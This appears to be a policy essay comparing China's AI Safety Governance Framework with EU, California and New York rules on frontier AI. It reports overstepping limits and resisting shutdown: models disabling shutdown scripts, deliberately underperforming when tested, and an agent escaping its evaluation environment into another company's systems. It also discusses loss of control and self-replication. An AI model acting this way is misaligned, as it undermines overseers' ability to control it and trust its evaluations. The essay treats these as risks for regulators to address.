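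TC260 gave more practical advice about weapons in the same edition. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It asked developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of their training sets and to get better at tracing how people ultimately use their systems.

Version 2.0 went further on both subjects. According to Sheehan and Singer, it contains perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models gain knowledge in training that people can use for peaceful or harmful ends. TC260 warned that extremists might get weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. One of its remedies was again to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but this can't stop a model from looking up the same material.

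The drafters now considered that an AI system's intelligence might jump suddenly and unexpectedly far, and that the system might then gather resources and seek power. According to The Straits Times, they added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which a later expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. They also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The comparison is fair for most risks but too generous to version 2.0 on loss of control, because one-click control has the same limits as any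 other off switch.

By September 2026 the drafters could cite actual incidents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", based on industry reports. Some models had disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others had detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In other cases, a model broke out of its test environment and into real systems, apparently to get a better score. TC260 names no company, but this last description fits an incident in July 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from its evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

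As a result, loss of control now appears in more than one part of the Framework. TC260 lists disobedient and deceptive behaviour among the inherent faults of models, next to invented facts and weak safeguards. The possibility of AI escaping human control altogether remains among the derivative risks, which cover wider effects on society. The distinction is useful because engineers can test today whether a model obeys a shutdown command, without first settling whether AI might one day seek power.

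The preface to version 3.0 also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. TC260 sees signs that this is already speeding up progress. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control, but it does not suggest slowing down.

Thorbecke thinks TC260 translated version 3.0 into English because it was clearly writing for Western readers. The translation is weak evidence of this, since versions 1.0 and 2.0 were also translated into English. TC260 also released all three during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, partly because version 1.0 had already led to new domestic standards. The yearly schedule is enough to explain why version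 3.0 appeared shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington.

### How version 3.0 sorts and grades risks

Inherent risks come from the technology itself. They include biased algorithms, poisoned training data, flaws in chips or software, and models that deceive their testers. TC260 notes that outsiders can't easily audit the safeguards of closed models, and that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose developers can't update every copy. It also counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

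Application risks arise when people use AI. The drafters describe four kinds for agents. If a factory used an agent for purchasing, for example, a thief could steal the agent's login details and place orders, a planted instruction could divert it from its task, a tampered software tool could feed it false prices, and false entries in its memory could spoil its orders for months. Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on managing such risks, which takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices together. Earlier in 2026, TC260 had published a 90-page report on agents. It focused on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though aisafetychina saw some concern about loss of human control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene.

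Another group of application risks concerns embodied AI, meaning AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. A machine that misreads a sensor or invents a fact can injure someone. The drafters also worry about machines that work in groups, because a fault in one warehouse robot could spread through the fleet.

Chinese policy gives cyberattacks similar attention. People with little skill can now use AI to launch complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language. TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system and, in serious cases, cause widespread damage without warning. Chinese officials also see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a foreign threat. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information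 infrastructure.

Derivative risks are the effects of AI on society, the environment, culture and ethics. Version 2.0 introduced this class, which includes job losses.

The chapter on technical countermeasures has the same three parts as the chapter on risks, so a company can look up the remedy for a risk in the matching part. How much the company should do depends on the grade of the risk. The grade depends on the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five grades in version 2.0: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

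Two hypothetical systems show how this might work. Their grades are only illustrative, because TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt the method.

| | Recipe chatbot | Power-grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Home cooking, where a wrong answer seldom does serious harm | Electricity supply, where a wrong action could black out a city |
| Level of intelligence | Answers questions | Plans and carries out switching operations |
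| Scale | 20 million users | 30 control-room staff, but millions of households |
| Plausible grade | Low or moderate | Major or extremely serious |

For the recipe chatbot, labels, a filter and a way for users to complain might be enough. The operator of the grid agent would need much more: tests on a simulated grid, human approval for each important operation, and a way to run the network by hand if the agent fails. The example also shows that "scale" is ambiguous. The chatbot scores far higher if scale means the number of users, but the grid agent could easily score higher if it means the number of people a failure would affect.

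The method works less well for a frontier model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Such a model might be able to break into a bank or help design a pathogen, but two of the three factors would lower its grade, because its application is research and its users are a few hundred engineers. A regulator could decide that a high enough level of intelligence outweighs the other two, and the wording of version 3.0 allows additional factors. But a method based on how people use AI tends to give little weight to a dangerous model that hardly anyone uses yet.

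TC260 also wants to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, a goal that was not among the principles of version 1.0. It commits only to studying these norms and sets no deadline for adopting any. It has also added threats to human survival and development to the risks that call for timely action.

TC260 still makes innovation the first priority, as in 2024, but in the same sentence it makes preventing risks the "starting point" and the goal of governance. The two aims are compatible as long as safety measures don't hold up innovation much. TC260 doesn't say which aim should prevail when a safety test would delay an important model by six months. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

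Other official and semi-official documents give catastrophic risk less attention than the Framework does. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. Concordia AI also found that an official white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not AI's role in biological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

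### Xi's speech and the "four questions"

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending for the first time. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must keep improving their measures against loss of control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the passage. MIRI, an American research institute that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a representative sample of what Chinese leaders say about AI. The speech still matters because lower officials build policy on such wording.

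Two months later, TC260 rewrote the Framework's principle on loss of control, using Xi's list almost word for word and in the same order. The Framework also seems to have influenced Xi. He told the authorities to watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and the Framework already had classes with nearly those names.

Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not have control over nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement, but it was more specific than most of what came later because it named both a catastrophe and a decision that humans must keep. The July speech covers far more but leaves nearly all the detail to others.

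There is good reason to think the concern is sincere. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, which no Chinese leader would want. But the same desire to keep the Party in control could lead officials to worry more about an AI system that spreads forbidden ideas than about one that is learning to deceive its testers.

The preface to version 3.0 says that the drafters sought the right answers to four "questions of the times" (*shidai zhi wen*) about AI, but it does not list them. The phrase is Party language for the great problems of an era, and Xi has often told officials to answer the questions of China, the world, the people and the times. The four questions about AI may well come from one of his speeches, as the principle on loss of control does. The preface asks directly whether AI will develop faster than people can foresee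 and control, but the text does not identify this as one of the four.

### Emergency planning and CnAISDA

Early in 2025, high-level Chinese plans on public safety and emergencies began to mention AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. This brought AI into the country's existing emergency management system, which also covers floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Chinese emergency law divides the work into prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

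The later stages, response and recovery, are easier to extend to AI. If an agent shut down a port's computers, the authorities could isolate the network, restore backups and look for the cause, much as they would after an ordinary cyberattack. Prevention and warning are harder, because someone has to recognize a dangerous model before it does damage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies emergency planning to disasters at least as bad as a major natural disaster. Its two main examples are malicious people who use AI to build weapons of mass destruction and an AI system that evades its creators, gathers resources and copies itself. If a system copied itself across many countries, a national plan for response and recovery might achieve very little.

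In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about incidents involving "super intelligence" and hold regular talks. SCSP (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow down. Thorbecke doubts that the channel will be reliable, because Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. She would prefer companies and researchers to share information directly, before an incident happens.

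Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an international AI summit in France in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI ethicist Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, all of whom have warned publicly about the dangers of very advanced AI.

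The Chinese name, which translates as "research network", describes CnAISDA better than the English one, because CnAISDA brings institutions together and gives foreign researchers a point of contact. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Such meetings can spread ideas among Chinese experts who advise the government, but they do not give CnAISDA any power to inspect a model or delay its release.

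CnAISDA may also lose its international role. Geopolitechs expects the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Version 3.0 offers some support for this view, because its principles name the new organization as a platform for international cooperation and do not mention CnAISDA.

### What binds?

The Framework has no legal force, but companies have reasons to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. In the Chinese version of the interview, from 央视新闻 (CCTV News), Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company.

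The Framework is most useful as a standard for judging whether a company has met a vague duty, such as the duty to take "effective measures". After an accident, a company that had ignored one of the Framework's safeguards would find it harder to argue that its measures had been effective.

TC260 can also turn its advice into standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan for the necessary standards. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to make this kind of guidance binding much faster than the United States does.

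How quickly a recommendation becomes a rule depends on its subject, as two neighbouring recommendations in version 1.0 of the Framework show. TC260 called for standards and regulations on labelling AI output, and a year later China had a mandatory labelling standard. The Framework was not the only cause, since the CAC was already drafting the labelling rules in September 2024. TC260 also proposed registering AI systems that reached a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. This would have been a capability-based rule, but the filing system still depends on what a service does and whom it reaches. Labels are cheap to add and deal with a visible problem. A capability threshold would fall mainly on China's strongest developers, and officials would need a reliable way to measure capability.

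Officials acknowledge that testing is still a weak point. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework Focuses On"), where Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, also describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. This would be a sensible structure for testing dangerous capabilities, but it still needs the tests themselves.

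No published Chinese rule appears to require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading human control. No rule appears to name such capabilities as grounds for stopping a release, either. The tests in the filing standard cover what a chatbot says, and the guidelines on agents are advisory. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors but do not require them to. Seventeen Chinese companies have endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments. Officials have promised broader AI legislation but have not published a draft.

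The rules on ethics review come closest to addressing loss of control and other catastrophic risks. Some highly autonomous systems need a second review by outside experts, and a review committee can refuse to approve a project. But reviewers judge a research plan, often before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do, so they can approve a project that produces a model with unexpected abilities.

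The authorities can act even without an explicit rule. The CAC can withhold a filing number or suspend a service, and few Chinese companies would defy an informal request from a regulator with close ties to the Party. If officials knew that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could almost certainly keep it off the Chinese market. The larger problem is that they might not find out, because no rule requires the developer to look for such abilities or report them.

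Some developers and outside groups do look for these risks. Concordia AI runs a platform for monitoring frontier models, and in August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Such warnings could prompt the CAC to act, but Concordia AI cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model.

The timing of tests matters most for open-weight models. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a test would have to take place before the developer released them. China introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

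## How do Western rules aimed at catastrophic risk work?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to look for dangers that China's filing tests leave out, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or evade human control. These laws regulate models by capability, and they apply when the computation used to train a model passes a threshold. None requires officials to approve a model before its release. The laws rely mainly on safety frameworks, documents in which a company states what it would consider too dangerous and what it would do about it.

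### How a safety framework works

Companies wrote such frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The details differ, but the basic method has four steps. For biological weapons, it might work like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a person with basic training in biology to make a known pathogen.
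2. It sets a threshold. For example, a model might cross the line if people using it write workable laboratory plans much more often than people with only a search engine.
3. It tests the model, including a version without the usual refusals, because a determined user might find a way around them.
4. If the model stays below the threshold, the company can go ahead. If the model crosses it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters, tighter security or access only for vetted users. If these aren't enough, it holds the model back.

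The third step is the hardest to do well. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or that the model noticed the test and deliberately did badly.

### The EU: a presumption and a code

The EU AI Act covers frontier models in its rules on general-purpose AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) to train it. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. By this estimate, a model with 110 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would be almost exactly at the threshold.

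Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does.

The Act states briefly that developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties apply either way, so Meta, which refused to sign, has to show in some other way that it complies.

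Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET also lists in its summary of the chapter:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The last of these is closest to the CAC's interest in services that can influence public opinion. But the Code addresses models that deceive people and undermine democratic processes, while the CAC also wants to stop accurate but unwelcome political information from spreading.

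For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then estimates the risk, adds a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail, and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the company may not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the Code builds on documents that companies already produced. The Framework resembles their existing safety policies, and a Model Report for each model resembles the "model cards" they publish at launch.

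The Model Report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, so that officials see more than the company's best examples. The company must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it submits an interim version first. In that case, the public may be using the model before officials have seen the full evidence that it is safe.

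### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's law, SB 53, is narrower. The state's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a model that used or is intended to use more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

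SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

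The words "single incident" in SB 53's definition exclude harm that builds up gradually. If a chatbot drove hundreds of users to self-harm over a year, the definition would probably not cover it, although China's rules on AI companions address this kind of harm.

A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the security of unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. Employees who work on these risks can report serious concerns to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

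SB 53 makes these promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the law largely lets companies decide what to promise. It doesn't set a level of capability at which a company must stop, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of such an incident is narrow. The theft of a frontier model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls must also be reported, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases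 catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was reported hurt, so any duty to report the break-in under SB 53 would depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI and how much it had raised the risk of catastrophe. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it injures anyone.

### New York: the same definitions, with a regulator

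New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's main definitions and thresholds almost word for word. It is weaker than the version legislators passed in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

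| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

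Unlike California, New York also has a dedicated office with the power to make rules. From January, large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles Chinese filing only in form, because the statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, and officials do not test the model.

The office is new and small, and Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). She said at the time that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026), which adds that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. A week later, New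 York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). If the office uses its powers actively, New York could adjust its detailed rules without passing a new law each time, much as the CAC does.

### Most Western regulation is about something else

These rules make up a small part of Western AI law. Most of the EU AI Act regulates uses of AI. It bans some practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps judges and the police. According to Levy and Perl, providers must assess whether such a system conforms to the Act, arrange human oversight and keep extensive technical records before they can sell it. Other systems have only transparency duties or none. California also regulates particular uses, as in its 2025 law on companion chatbots.

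The EU has also relaxed its timetable. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital rules. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, so the EU regulated the most powerful models before hiring software.

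The US federal government has put competitiveness ahead of catastrophic risk since early 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests of very large models to the government, using the 10^26-operation threshold that California later adopted. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December, he signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under his June 2026 order, developers can choose whether to give the government early access to frontier models.

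Congress has not agreed on a national standard either. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to override state laws on AI development for three years. Their draft was stricter than the state laws in one respect, because it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

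The United States still has no federal law that sets safety duties for frontier models, although members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterm elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

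### One model, four moments

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The company operates in China, the EU and California and has signed the EU Code. Its engineers discover that the model can break into corporate networks without human help.

| Moment | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No filing; possibly an ethics review | Notify the Commission; adopt a framework; run tests during development | Publish a framework and follow it |
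| Internal use | No filing | Under the Code, assess the risks of use; the Act's own reach is less clear | Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Publication of weights | No specific rule in the generative AI measures | Full risk assessment and Model Report | Public report with a summary of the risk assessments |
| Public launch | Safety assessment, algorithm filing and official tests before launch | Full risk assessment and Model Report; no official approval | Public report with a summary of the risk assessments; no official approval |

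**Training.** In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations, which it will usually know before training begins. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to finalize its framework. It must also choose when to run quick tests during development, for example each time it has used a certain amount of computation. In California, its duties begin when it starts a training run intended to pass 10^26 operations. In China, the company has nothing to file yet, though a highly autonomous system might need an ethics review.

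**Internal use.** Now the company lets its own engineers use the model to write code. In California, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. EU law is less clear. The Act mainly covers models on the market, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use may fall outside it if the use isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect other people's rights. But the company has signed the Code, so it has promised not to use a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. In China, the CAC might never learn that the model exists.

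The EU and California both treat making a model's weights publicly downloadable as a release. In the EU, the company would have to finish its full risk assessment first. The Code lists withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. This could be the most important one for a model that can hack, because recalling the model, another of the Code's remedies, doesn't work once the weights are public. In China, publishing weights doesn't by itself trigger the filing process.

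**Public launch.** Only China makes the company wait for officials, but the model could pass the filing tests despite its hacking ability. In the EU, the company has to test for this ability and may launch only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In California, it must do whatever it promised in its framework for a model with this ability and publish a summary. The European Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, while SB 53 only lets California's attorney general sue for a penalty.

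China can therefore stop a launch but doesn't require the test that would reveal this danger. The EU requires the test but lets the company decide whether to launch. California lets the company decide both which tests to run and whether to launch.

### Is computation a good measure of danger?

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. DeepSeek's near-frontier R1 model is built on V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3's training, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. As developers learn to get more from each operation, more near-frontier models will fall below any fixed threshold.

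A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest it, or also consider measures of capability.

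California's revenue threshold creates a different gap. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell could train one of the world's most powerful models without becoming a "large" developer. It would still have to publish basic facts about any model it released and report critical incidents, but it would not need a framework. SB 53's penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so the laboratory could not be fined under it for failing to meet the duties it does have.

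Defenders reply that the threshold only has to identify which companies must look for danger, not measure the danger itself. A company can work out how much computation it will use before training starts, but it can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. According to one defence of SB 53, in a bill analysis for the California Legislature, companies that reach 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

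This is a good argument for using computation as a first filter, provided that officials can correct its mistakes. The EU is better equipped than California to do so, because the Commission can change the threshold or designate a particular model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the law's scope. Under the final version, the state's technology department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. Legislators accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that this could require another law.

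### Can companies write their own rules?

The obvious objection to company frameworks is that the company that wants to sell a model also decides how much risk is acceptable, designs the tests and interprets the results. It can also change its requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust them if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Because the clause is part of the framework, OpenAI could probably use it without breaking its promise to follow the framework.

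Outsiders also have few ways to check on developers. A California Assembly committee wanted to require yearly outside audits from 2030, a date meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists other late concessions, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A $1 million penalty is also well under 1% of the cost of training a frontier model, so reputational damage may deter a company more than the fine.

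Levy and Perl's more basic complaint is that no major AI law defines acceptable risk in numbers. Aviation regulators do, allowing a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set a maximum failure rate for an AI system too, and that testers use statistical sampling to check whether the system meets it.

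Their proposal suits their own example, a car's automatic braking, much better than a frontier model. Testers can show a braking system thousands of slightly altered images and count the errors. But the method measures accidental failures and is not meant to cover deliberate attacks, and terrorists who want help with a pathogen will keep rephrasing their questions until something works. The Code instead accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical", which are easier to apply but also easier to manipulate.

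Defenders of company frameworks argue that nobody yet knows the right tests, and that a test written into a statute would soon become outdated. Company staff know their models best and can revise a test within weeks. This argument resembles the Chinese case for flexible rules, except that in China officials do most of the revising. Defenders can also point out that even a modest published promise is useful, because employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare it with what the company does. SB 53 strengthens this check by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

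That argument works only if the promises are worth keeping, and the Code is stronger than SB 53 on this point. Signatories must use state-of-the-art tests, justify their criteria for acceptable risk and show the AI Office their full results. In most cases they must also bring in independent testers. The AI Office still needs people who can judge whether a convincing justification is also sound. When the Code came out, its chairs called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

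## Can regulators learn from real uses in time to prevent a catastrophe?

Most of China's binding AI rules respond to what Zhang Linghan calls "concrete and observable risks". This approach lets regulators learn a lot from harms that are common, visible and small enough to put right, but they may not learn in time to prevent a disaster that no smaller ones precede. People on both sides of the debate mostly accept this, but they disagree about how likely such a disaster is, how much warning there would be and how serious the drawbacks of acting early are.

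### The case for starting with present uses

Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, defends China's approach in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026). Wang says governance is less about "stepping on the brakes" than about "putting up road signs" and "installing guardrails". In Wang's view, officials should define the red lines and leave companies room for trial and error within them.

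Wang's examples of high-risk uses are self-driving cars and smart healthcare, where mistakes tend to show up quickly as crashes or bad treatment. Wang wants mandatory standards and continuous monitoring for these uses. Wang also wants national laboratories to evaluate AI, and counts loss of control among the "red alert" issues that need international rules. But Wang does not explain in the interview where the red lines for a frontier model should be. Regulators can't find them by trial and error if crossing one once is enough to cause a catastrophe.

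*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar argument from the West. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They reject "nonproliferation", which means restricting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models. The Chinese government would be unlikely to adopt some of their proposals, such as protecting the free press. But they share China's preference for regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it.

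Real use reveals failures that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Hospitals could learn from this because they could stop using the tool. But the example also counts against Western safety frameworks, which depend on the kind of advance testing that failed here.

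Another reason is that early rules can lock in the wrong definitions. For example, a law that classifies all AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that decides people's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a strict division between automated and human decisions can discourage new forms of oversight that fall between the two.

This is a good argument against putting detailed definitions in a statute that legislators seldom amend. It is weaker against the kind of rules China uses. Flexibility is usually a reason for China to regulate AI step by step, but if the CAC can correct a bad definition within months, it risks less than other regulators by setting early rules on dangerous capabilities.

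Harm also depends on context. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarize the employee's public posts and then write a friendly email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

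AI agents weaken this argument. In the email example, the criminal makes the plan and the model only carries out the steps. An agent that can break into a network by itself also makes the plan, so the danger depends more on what the model can do and less on who is using it. The intended use still matters, because a security team can use the same agent to test its own network. But a regulator who looks only at intended use will miss much of the risk.

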